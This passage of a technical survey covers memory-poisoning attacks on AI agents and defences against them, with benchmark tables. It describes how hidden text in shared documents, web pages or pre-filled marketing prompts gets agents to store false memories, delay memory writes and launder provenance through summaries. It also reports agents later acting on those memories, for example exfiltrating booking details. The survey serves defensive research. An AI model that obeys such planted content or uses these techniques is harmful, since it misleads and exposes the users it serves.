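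MINJA's conditions were still idealised. The attacker had to interact with the agent over several turns, and one user's queries can affect another user's sessions only if the two share memory. Personal assistants usually keep each user's memory separate, and Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their study.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the user shares with the agent, and can't talk to the agent or access its memory directly. In this attack, which the paper calls sleeper memory poisoning, the document leads the agent to store a false memory about the user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

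The researchers matched documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories, making 700 pairs. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files. The table shows how often each model stored the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool, and how often the memory affected a related request once the system had retrieved it.

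| Model | Conversational memory stored | Action memory stored | Conversational memory used | Action memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

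Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better than the other models at refusing to store instructions about actions. Once such a memory was in its context, though, the model acted on it 60% of the time. It was much less cautious about its own notes than about the document, and memory poisoning exploits this weakness.

The attack's success depended on its wording. GPT-5.5 stored a conversational memory in 99.8% of cases under the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues tuned, but in only 4.2% under an older, simpler attack. GPT-5.5 also stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a runtime like Claude's or Gemini's, with different memory tools and a different way of presenting documents. Every model's rate fell when a separate program decided what to save, although DeepSeek V4 Pro's remained above 80%.

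The researchers had a separate model choose which memories to retrieve for each new conversation. It retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even when the false memory was in context, it affected only 0% to 6% of unrelated requests for conversational memories and 6% to 17% for actions. Selective retrieval therefore gives little protection on the requests the attacker is targeting, because a good retrieval system selects relevant memories and the poisoned memory is relevant to those requests.

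Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded on 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests for conversational memories, depending on the model, and on 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. A user might not notice, because the assistant can carry out the request while applying the false preference, just as the manager in the supplier example would still get a competent shortlist.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the figures confirm that the attack works outside the laboratory but don't estimate how often it would succeed. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

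### Cases in Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Copilot

Security researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning in commercial products before most of these benchmarks existed. Johann Rehberger's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on Google's Gemini that he reported to the company in December 2024. Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a document whose hidden text delayed the memory write until the user's next reply. The user asked for a summary and then gave an ordinary answer to a follow-up question, which Gemini treated as a request to save false details about the user. MPBench's commands that wait for the user's reply work the same way.

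Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. The user had to open the document and continue the conversation, and Gemini showed a notice with a link whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger accepted that the attack resembled phishing but argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant. He recommended that assistants ask for confirmation before saving anything new.

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates poisoning through consolidation. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a service for developing AI applications. When a session ended, Bedrock used a model to summarise it, and the summary became part of the system instructions in later sessions. Developers could keep these summaries for up to a year.

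The user asked the assistant to read a web page containing hidden text aimed at the model that summarises conversations for memory. The assistant answered normally, but the summary included the attacker's instructions alongside the user's travel plans. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to an outside server. An approval prompt during the first conversation would have shown nothing suspicious, because the summary was saved only after that conversation ended.

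Unit 42 had left Bedrock's optional protections against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon replied that enabling them would effectively prevent the attack. Unit 42 agreed that they would stop this particular attack, but described the underlying problem as prompt injection in general, not a vulnerability in Bedrock.

Companies have since begun to use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Most of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened an assistant, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to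 remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were readily available.

The 50 prompts Microsoft counted show that businesses want to influence assistants' memories, but Microsoft did not count how many of the prompts changed a memory. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot.

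These links also avoid one of the main defences against indirect injection because the prompt, like pasted text, arrives as the user's own message and carries the user's authority, even though a marketing department wrote it. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That should work for an obvious advertisement, but a short note naming a website as a good source on personal finance could easily pass for something the user once said.

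## Screening what memory stores and returns

A runtime can check a memory before saving it, when a later request retrieves it, or just before the model acts on it. A check before saving can use the conversation or document that the memory came from, but not the requests that will later retrieve it. A check at retrieval can use the current request and the other matching memories, but often only a short note remains of the original text. A check just before the model acts can compare the memory with what the agent is about to do.

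Screening time also depends on when the check runs. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its write-time filter takes about 2 milliseconds per saved entry. A check at retrieval runs again for every request and takes longer as more memories are retrieved.

### Trust scores

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested trust scores on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. Staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user. The attack makes the agent store a false instruction that redirects questions about one patient to another patient's record. The defence works as follows:

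1. A guard model and some fixed checks give each candidate entry a score from 0 to 1. They consider whether the agent's code is safe, relevant to the question and correct, and they look for known redirection phrases.
2. The runtime saves the entry only if its score is high enough.
3. At retrieval, the runtime lowers the scores of older entries, excludes any that fall below a threshold and ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the request.

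The defence was too strict in one run and too lenient in another. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, it scored no candidate above 0.4 and rejected all 23, including harmless ones, so the memory was free of poisoned entries only because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned.

A different threshold would not have fixed the second run. No entry scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range gives the same result. Lowering scores with age would not have helped much either. If scores fell by 10% a month and the threshold were 0.5, a poisoned entry that started at 1.0 would remain usable for more than six months. A true entry with the same starting score would expire at the same time.

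Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" and not a security filter, because the guard rated well-phrased attacks as trustworthy. Part of the score also came from comparing answers with the test dataset's correct ones, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. Both models are old, and a newer guard might score entries better.

### Finding the odd one out

Legitimate memories can weaken an attack even without a filter. Sunil and colleagues found that an attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the agent's memory started empty, but about 7% of the time when it already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The legitimate entries were more similar to the question, so they took most of the three retrieval slots. When the agent could retrieve ten memories, the success rate rose to 38%.

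A-MemGuard, which its developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes systematic use of the other memories. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a stored rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails. The rule seems sensible on its own, but it helps an attacker who sends an urgent-looking phishing email. A-MemGuard would handle it like this:

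1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the current request, four by default.
2. For each memory separately, the model writes out how that memory bears on the request. A-MemGuard reduces this text to a short chain of linked concepts, called a reasoning path.
3. It scores how far each path departs from the others. If three memories lead the agent to check the sender and one leads it to act at once, the fourth stands out.
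4. It removes memories whose paths exceed a threshold and stores those paths in a separate "lesson" memory.
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with stored lessons and revises the plan if it resembles an earlier mistake.

The last step is to check memories when the agent uses them. This is meant to break a cycle in which the agent acts on a false memory, saves the result as a success and then relies on that result too.

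The conference abstract for *A-MemGuard* reports that the defence cuts attack success rates by over 95%. That matches the retrieval stage of the hospital-records test, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The success rate of the complete attack fell less, from 100% to 36.2% in two of the four combinations of model and retrieval method, 12.8% in another and 6.4% in the last. On general-knowledge questions, the complete attack still succeeded 18% to 43% of the time, compared with 28% to 54% without a defence.

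A-MemGuard also affected accuracy when there was no attack. On hospital records, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 points in three of the four combinations and rose by 1.3 points in the other. A-MemGuard was still more accurate than the three rival defences that Wei and colleagues tested.

Retrieving more memories made the undefended agent more vulnerable but helped A-MemGuard. In one hospital-records configuration, raising the number retrieved from two to eight cut the complete attack's success rate from 42.1% to 4.3%, because the comparison included more true memories.

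A-MemGuard's comparison depends on most of the retrieved memories being true, which Wei and colleagues assume. If an attacker has planted three of four retrieved memories, A-MemGuard may remove the true one because it differs from the others. The comparison is also impossible when a request retrieves only one record. *MemForm* (2026), which adapts A-MemGuard to another memory design, skips the check in that case. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that the method doesn't apply to memories that store bare facts, because those have no reasoning paths to compare. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, report that forged records of an agent's own reasoning defeated both a keyword filter and A-MemGuard.

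### Finding entries that are too alike

MemShield, from an ICML 2026 workshop, looks for the opposite sign. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, assume that an attacker plants several entries at once, and that these share an author, a time and a context. Their system checks each batch of retrieved memories in up to three steps:

1. A structural detector reads only the entries' metadata. It measures how many pairs were written close together, how often authors repeat and how many entries come from the same context, such as one session. If the combined score is too high, it flags the batch without calling a model.
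2. Otherwise, a judge model estimates the probability that each entry is malicious. MemShield takes the highest estimate and flags the batch if it exceeds a second threshold.
3. MemShield accepts any batch that passes both checks.

In one example, three of four retrieved entries have the same author and session and were written within four seconds of each other. These three form three of the six possible pairs, so the timing measure is 0.50. The four entries have two authors, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, and three of the four share a context, which gives 0.75. The detector combines these values into a score of 0.91, which is above its threshold of 0.78, so it flags the batch.

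The developers set the judge's threshold with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. Suppose the judge scores 30 clean batches and the threshold is the second-highest of those scores. If a new clean batch comes from the same kind of traffic, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 31. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/31, or about 6.5%. The guarantee for MemShield has the general form

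P(flag | clean) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

where N is the number of clean calibration batches and α is the chosen error rate. With N = 30 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 8.2%. It holds for any judge model, even a bad one.

The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning the new batch and the calibration batches could swap places without changing the statistics. If a user changes jobs and the agent starts storing very different notes, the old calibration may no longer apply. The bound is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee 8.2% for every model or dataset.

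The 8.2% bound on false alarms does not cover the structural detector. The developers set that detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so it should flag about 5% of clean batches by itself. Deshmukh and Das describe the complete system in their conference abstract as within the bound, but it flagged an average of 9.6% of clean batches across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, and more than 10% in 23 of them. For an agent that retrieves memories 50 times a day, a 9.6% rate would mean about five false alarms daily.

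Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch attacks. With one Mistral model, the judge gave such high probabilities that its threshold rose to 1.0, so it raised no false alarms and caught no attacks. On average, the judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches, while the structural detector alone caught 99%. MemShield also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to detection in these tests.

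Deshmukh and colleagues report that MemShield needed 67.8% fewer judge calls than sending everything to the judge. Most of that saving probably comes from the mix of test traffic, which had 60 poisoned batches for every 30 clean ones. If the structural detector flags 99% of the poisoned batches and 5% of the clean ones, about 61 of every 90 batches (68%) never reach the judge. In ordinary use almost every batch is clean, so the judge would read about 95% of them.

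Attackers can also avoid looking coordinated. The share of attacks caught fell to 73% when attackers varied the entries' authors, 87% when they spread out the timing and 47% when they evaded all three measures. MemShield does not cover a single planted entry. It might also struggle with personal assistants, because the agent writes most entries, often several at the end of a session, so true memories would share the same metadata.

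*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) applies a similar idea to content by removing groups of retrieved passages that are unusually similar to each other and to the request. A higher similarity threshold for removal preserves more accuracy on clean requests but lets more attacks through. According to the paper, a threshold chosen for one embedding model (the component that measures similarity) may not work for another.

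### When a false fact looks like a true one

MPBench's detector results suggested that filters miss plausible falsehoods. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this with an attack that contained only false statements. In one case, the user had 20 playlists on a music service and the planted entry gave the number as 15. The entry contained no command, hidden text or suspicious link.

Karunanidhi added three false entries for each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term conversational memory. These entries made up about 1.2% of the stored text. The agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and a false entry ranked first for every question. A four-stage filter screened all 360 entries before they were saved and rejected none.

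With a model as its final stage, the filter caught 83.2% of indirect injections in a separate test and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. But nothing in a sentence about 15 playlists shows that the number is wrong. A filter would need outside information to catch the error, as it would with a false claim about a company's login page, but the memory may be the only record.

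The objection applies to content judged in isolation. A filter that compares a new entry with trusted memories can at least detect a contradiction, though it can't always tell which version is right. *MemPoison* includes a simple consistency check of this kind:

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × changed detail + 0.20 × update wording

Each term ranges from 0 to 1, and the runtime rejects an entry whose risk exceeds 0.58. Suppose a trusted memory contains a supplier's billing email, and a new entry records a change to it. If the word overlap is 0.6 and the other two terms are 1, the risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the runtime rejects the entry whether the supplier really changed its address or an attacker invented the change.

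Records of an agent's own work pose similar problems. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found that an anomaly detector couldn't distinguish records containing forged reasoning from genuine ones. An agent that ignored its memory and repeated every safety step resisted all the attacks, but it gave up the time savings that genuine records would have provided.

### Dormant corruption

Screening is also difficult when a memory does no harm until later, as with the sleeper memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted. *MemPoison* calls this context-triggered dormant corruption. An example is a note that tells the agent to cc an outside address on the monthly financial report.

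The benchmark tests for this by removing a planted record and measuring how much the agent's response changes, both for an ordinary request and for one that matches the trigger. The activation shift is the difference between the two measurements. It averaged 0.242 for dormant records, so they had much more influence once the trigger appeared.

*MemPoison* compares dormant records with two other attacks. In a direct attack, one record is openly harmful. In a split attack, several records look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. The table gives the percentage of poisoned cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

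| Defence | Acts at | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | Retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Filter for unusual entries | Writing | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Consistency check | Writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Sanitising entries | Writing | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Model judge | Writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Source ranking, unusual-entry filter and consistency check | Both | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

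The consistency check cut direct attacks by about 89% but dormant ones by only 64%. A note about future reports may not contradict anything in memory, so the check has less to compare it with.

*MemPoison* concludes that write-time checks have a structural blind spot. That seems right for rules like the consistency check, but the model judge cut both direct and dormant attacks by about three quarters. The judge used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and had no access to the future request, though the attacks were not tuned to evade it. Some dormant records can probably be detected when they are written, since an instruction to send reports to an unfamiliar address looks suspicious before anyone requests a report. A false preference would be harder to spot.

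The defences in the table reduced accuracy without an attack only slightly, from 94.4% to about 93% or 94%. But the consistency check and the unusual-entry filter let the background records into memory without screening them, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often they reject a genuine update. Where a threshold could be adjusted, the developers aimed to keep only 85% of clean entries. They also tested the extreme case of rejecting every new entry. This cut successful attacks to 3.7%, but the agent then answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a genuine update.

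### Ranking memories by source

If a filter can't recognise a false statement, the runtime can still give less weight to statements from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. Aegis adds a bonus for trusted sources to each memory's similarity score. Leaving out terms that don't affect the comparison, the formula is

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

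An untrusted web page or tool result has a trust value of 0, and the user's own conversation has 0.7. The default weights are 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so a memory from the user's conversation gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, enough to offset a similarity gap of 0.105/0.60 = 0.175. The false entries in the experiment still ranked above the trusted memories because they were phrased like the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32.

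Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust. The bonus rose to 0.245, enough to overcome a similarity gap of 0.544. The table shows the calculation for two pairs of memories, using invented similarities.

| Memory | Source | Similarity | Score, default weights | Score, changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | Trusted | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False version of it | Untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
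| Needed evidence | Untrusted | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Loosely related remark | Trusted | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

The default weights rank the false version above the true fact. The changed weights correct that but rank a loosely related remark above the evidence the agent needs. No untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one with a similarity above about 0.46, because similarity can't exceed 1. For each question, the agent retrieved 15 of about 250 memories, so trusted text on roughly the right subject could easily take all 15 places.

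The experiments showed both effects. Each row of the next table gives the agent's accuracy on the same 120 questions.

| Contents of memory | No trust bonus | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| True facts trusted, false facts untrusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The same, with 19% of the text harmless but untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| Needed evidence untrusted, no false facts | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the last row, the penalty removed all the needed evidence for every one of the 120 questions. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is safer than a false answer, but the memory was still useless. The 70.0% figure makes the defence look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, so removing it lost nothing useful and also removed distractions. With the default weights, accuracy in the first situation was 31.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the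 result with no defence.

Few real agents would get all their evidence from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional to the share that comes from such sources, so an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from them would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The untrusted share could be much higher for an assistant that mainly reads email.

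Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight works for this formula and this pattern of similarities. Multiplying instead of adding might do better. *MemPoison*'s source ranking multiplies similarity by 1.0 for background context and 0.4 for tool results. In the worked example, this correctly ranks the true fact above the false version (0.50 to 0.33) and the needed evidence above the remark (0.32 to 0.30). But the second margin is very small, and the method barely reduced direct or dormant attacks in *MemPoison*'s own tests. A lower rank probably doesn't help much when the planted record is the only relevant one.

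Karunanidhi proposes reserving some retrieval slots for untrusted memories but limiting how many they can fill. Nobody has tested this in Aegis, and the limit would have to be chosen carefully, because a limit of three slots would have left room for all three false entries in the original attack. The runtime can also use a memory's source to decide whether to allow an action, without having to remove the memory from the agent's context.

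### The cost when nobody is attacking

Most of an agent's memories come from ordinary use, so even a small error rate in a defence can affect many requests. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four simple defences on five long conversations with no attacks in them. Each run had 750 turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik ran every test three times. The agent and the defences all used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

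| Defence | Acts at | What it blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known injection phrases | Writing | Nothing | +0.7 | 0% |
| Source check | Writing | Nothing | +0.8 | 0% |
| Model-based anomaly detector | Writing | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Model-based retrieval filter | Retrieval | 2.2% of memories judged | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | Both | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

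Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, but the study could have missed a loss of one or two points. The gain of 4.7 points isn't evidence of a benefit, because blocking one turn changes the notes the agent writes afterwards, and accuracy on one conversation varied by up to nine points even with defences that blocked nothing. The test couldn't reveal errors in the source check, because the conversations had no source labels and the check treated every turn as the user's.

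The retrieval filter's errors affected more questions than its per-memory accuracy suggests. It judged ten memories per question, so a 2.2% error rate would affect about 20% of questions if the errors were independent. In practice, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 removed memories found that only two removals were justified. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but removing them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases.

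An earlier version of the study reported that this filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that about two thirds of the loss came from using a different model to answer when the filter was on. The same error can occur when a defence is tested on a different model from the baseline, unless that model is also tested without the defence.

The retrieval filter checked each memory without the question or the conversation the memory came from, and it could remove the same harmless note every time it was retrieved. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter both, but has not tested this. Doing so would use more tokens, and the runtime would have to keep a link from each memory to its original source.

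## Provenance and authority in memory

Filters and rankings work poorly when a false memory looks just like a true one. A runtime can instead let the agent keep a doubtful memory but limit the actions that memory can trigger. This requires a provenance label on each entry, recording where the content came from, and a rule about which sources may trigger which actions.

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. The user has told it to pay a supplier through account A. An email then arrives, apparently from the supplier, giving a new account, B, and the agent saves a note of it in memory. When the runtime next consolidates memory, it merges the note with the user's entry and keeps the newer account number. Weeks later, the supplier's invoice falls due.

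### Truth and authority

The accuracy of payment details is separate from the authority of their source. An email from outside the company saying that the supplier now uses account B may be accurate, since suppliers do change banks, but it has no authority over the company's money. If the user mistypes account A, the wrong number still has the user's full authority. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) build a memory system on this distinction, and write that trust in it "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

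Authority is usually easier for a program to determine. The runtime has a record that the account number came in by email, but it would have to check with the bank to find out whose account it is.

A memory's authority also depends on how the agent uses it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user intends to book it. Similarly, the supplier's email is good evidence when the user asks what the supplier wrote. Ranking memories by source would rank the email lower even for that question, whereas an authority check only matters when the agent tries to pay.

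A model can't determine from a memory's wording whether the memory came from a source that could authorise an action. Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversation histories, each pair sharing the same claim and the same later task. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came only from a source that couldn't authorise the action. They then gave seven models the claim as a memory without its source. The models took the action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and 49.4% of the authorised ones.

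### How a summary creates authority

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how stored information can lose the record of its source, which they call provenance laundering. A model that condenses notes may rewrite "an email gives account B" as "the user pays this supplier through account B". The entry keeps the account number but now looks like the user's own history.

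The attack success rate can be low even when most memories misrepresent where their content came from. When one small model wrote the memories, only 8.3% of attacks led to an unauthorised action, but 99.0% of the memories presented outside content as user history or something similar. The researchers had told the model to write helpful memories without mentioning sources, so these rates apply to a careless design.

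Zhan and colleagues tested instructions adapted from several widely used memory systems, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave some unauthorised claims more authority than their source allowed, and in the remaining one it saved none of these claims. On average, the models saved 26.0% of the unauthorised claims and gave too much authority to 17.8% of the total, or about two thirds of those they saved. When the researchers made sure the models kept nearly all the claims, instructions to preserve the speaker and any endorsement cut the share given too much authority from 55.8% to 9.9%.

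Laundering doesn't require an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, used ordinary office histories in which managers grant, narrow and withdraw permissions. In one, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then restricts this to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the memory adopts the broader category. Models that updated structured memory step by step created false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memories with correct ones, agents took the unauthorised action in one of 390 trials.

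### Authority fixed by origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes to fix an entry's authority when the runtime writes it, and never to let later rewriting raise it. This extends to memory the kind of labels that CaMeL and FIDES attach to data during a task. The supplier's email would go through the system like this:

1. The email arrives through an outside channel, so the runtime labels it untrusted. It looks only at the channel, so an email that describes itself as "bank-confirmed" gets the same label.
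2. The agent's note about account B inherits that label, because the agent wrote it from the email. So does any summary that includes the note.
3. When the invoice falls due and the model requests a payment to B, a runtime gate checks where the account number came from.
4. The gate looks for two independent trusted sources that support B, such as the company's supplier registry and a confirmation from the bank. If it finds them, the payment goes ahead.
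5. Otherwise, the gate needs the user's authorisation for this particular payment, and refuses without it.

The user's authorisation works once and covers the exact account and amount. If the agent changes the account afterwards, the authorisation is void.

A trusted tool's output also inherits the untrusted status of its input. If the agent passes the emailed number to the company's accounting program and the program returns it, the number is still untrusted. Sending ten emails that agree doesn't help an attacker either, because the gate counts only trusted sources.

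Xu and colleagues apply a similar rule to each separate claim in a memory:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support it

Only a recorded event, such as a user's confirmation of the same target and type of action, can raise the authority of information in memory. If an entry combines the supplier's address from the user with an account number from the email, the address would therefore have full authority but the account number would not.

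### What the proofs cover

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing every state a system can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two trusted sources. In all 3,270 reachable states, untrusted memory never caused a consequential action without the required support. A second machine check started from every state that satisfied the safety condition, including unreachable ones, and found that no single step could violate that condition. Louck worked out by hand the argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions.

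The proof assumes that the runtime labels every item correctly when it arrives. If someone takes over the supplier registry, its false entries count as trusted. Requiring two sources limits the damage from one such takeover, but when Louck simulated two independent takeovers, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. The gate must also trace the account number to the memory that supplied it. Louck acknowledges that this is hard when a model assembles a value from several fragments, and that one supporting study relied on text matching that an attacker could evade.

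In the main benchmark, which used eight models, none of the 192 attack attempts through each route succeeded, while laundering attacks succeeded 47% to 68% of the time against Louck's versions of earlier defences. The zero success rate follows almost directly from the rule when the labels are right, so it mostly confirms that the program implements the rule. Xu and colleagues also tested their own gate with bad labels. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and with 10% of actions marked less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded. When 20% of the provenance was missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through.

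PerMIT has proofs for interactions of any length, checked in another system called Lean 4. As in FIDES, the main model sees only a reference to the emailed account number, and a quarantined model searches untrusted memory. Before the main model can use the number, a confirmation step displays it with its source and the user's original instruction. One theorem guarantees that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. The other covers the agent's behaviour more broadly:

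same confirmation displays and decisions → same behaviour by the agent

It compares two runs that have the same starting state, user messages and random choices but different untrusted content. Any difference in what the agent does must come from something displayed at the confirmation step.

The theorems assume that the display is faithful and that approval expresses the user's authority. They don't show that the user approved the right account. A PerMIT confirmation is also broader than Louck's, because it lets the agent reuse the confirmed value with the same tool for any purpose. Once the user has confirmed account B for payments, the guarantee would not stop the agent from paying a different supplier's invoice into that account.

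### Finer lineage

If every note written after reading an untrusted email becomes untrusted, many harmless notes will lose their authority too. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, record how strongly each earlier item influenced a new one. Every entry has a digital signature and a list of parents, each with a weight from 0 to 1. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and an entry takes the worst level among its strong parents:

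level(entry) = max{ level(parent) : weight(parent) > τ }

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose τ is 0.3. The merged entry with account B has the email as a parent with weight 0.9 and the user's old entry with weight 0.4, so its level is max(3, 0) = 3. A note about office hours, written in the same session, has the email as a parent with weight 0.1 and the user's message with weight 0.8. The email's weight is below the threshold, so the note stays at level 0.

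A signature alone wouldn't distinguish these notes, because the agent wrote and signed both. Ouyang and Hou demonstrate this with an agent that summarises a supplier document in one session and uses the summary in the next. A system that checked only signatures accepted the summary and let the agent send an email because of it. MemLineage traced the summary to the document and blocked the email.

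When a payment fails the check, MemLineage can replace the untrusted value with a trusted one instead of refusing. In the example, it could replace account B with the user's account A and continue. On six banking tasks with attacks, this version blocked every attack and completed five tasks, while the version that refused completed four. In a live test of the supplier-document case, an undefended agent carried out the planted action in 25% of 20 trials and the defended agent in none. These samples are tiny, and the true rate with the defence in the live test could still be as high as 16%.

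The weights are the weak point, because a second model can estimate them and an attacker may be able to influence that model. Repeated summarising also weakens the link. In one schedule that Ouyang and Hou tested, the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, so the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which breaks the chain if the threshold is 0.3. An entry with no strong parent counts as trusted by default, so the emailed account would regain its authority. Developers can reverse the default, but this causes more false alarms. Louck simulated a lineage system with perfect links and found that the stricter default stopped laundering through summaries but also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Attacks that passed through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

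### Visible and enforced labels

A runtime can show provenance labels to the model and leave the decision to the model, or it can enforce the labels itself. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared the two approaches on six current models, using a simulated office assistant that handled payment accounts, billing contacts and report recipients for twenty invented companies over 60 sessions.

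The user stated 20 legitimate details directly, and another 15 appeared only in outside documents. Motwani also planted 30 false or malicious items in documents. Ten added an action, such as copying material to an outside address, ten contradicted something the user had said, and ten supplied a detail the user had never given. A related request came between 1 and 40 sessions after each planted item. Five versions of the workload gave 150 planted items per model. Every five sessions, the runtime merged entries on the same topic.

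The supplier's email would play out differently under the study's three conditions:

| Condition | Memory when the invoice falls due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | One entry with account B and no source | The agent pays B |
| Visible labels | One merged entry with account B, marked untrusted | A cautious model asks the user, and another may pay B |
| Enforced labels | Separate entries for A (from the user) and B (untrusted) | The user's entry outranks the email, and the agent pays A |

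With enforcement, untrusted memory can't start an action by itself. If the user has never given an account and the model proposes account B, the runtime shows the source and asks the user to confirm. Once the user approves account B, it counts as the user's own statement. The simulated user approved one in ten requests to confirm a planted value.

The next table gives the percentage of planted items that each model saved, and the percentage that later caused a wrong action.

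| Model | Saved | No labels | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

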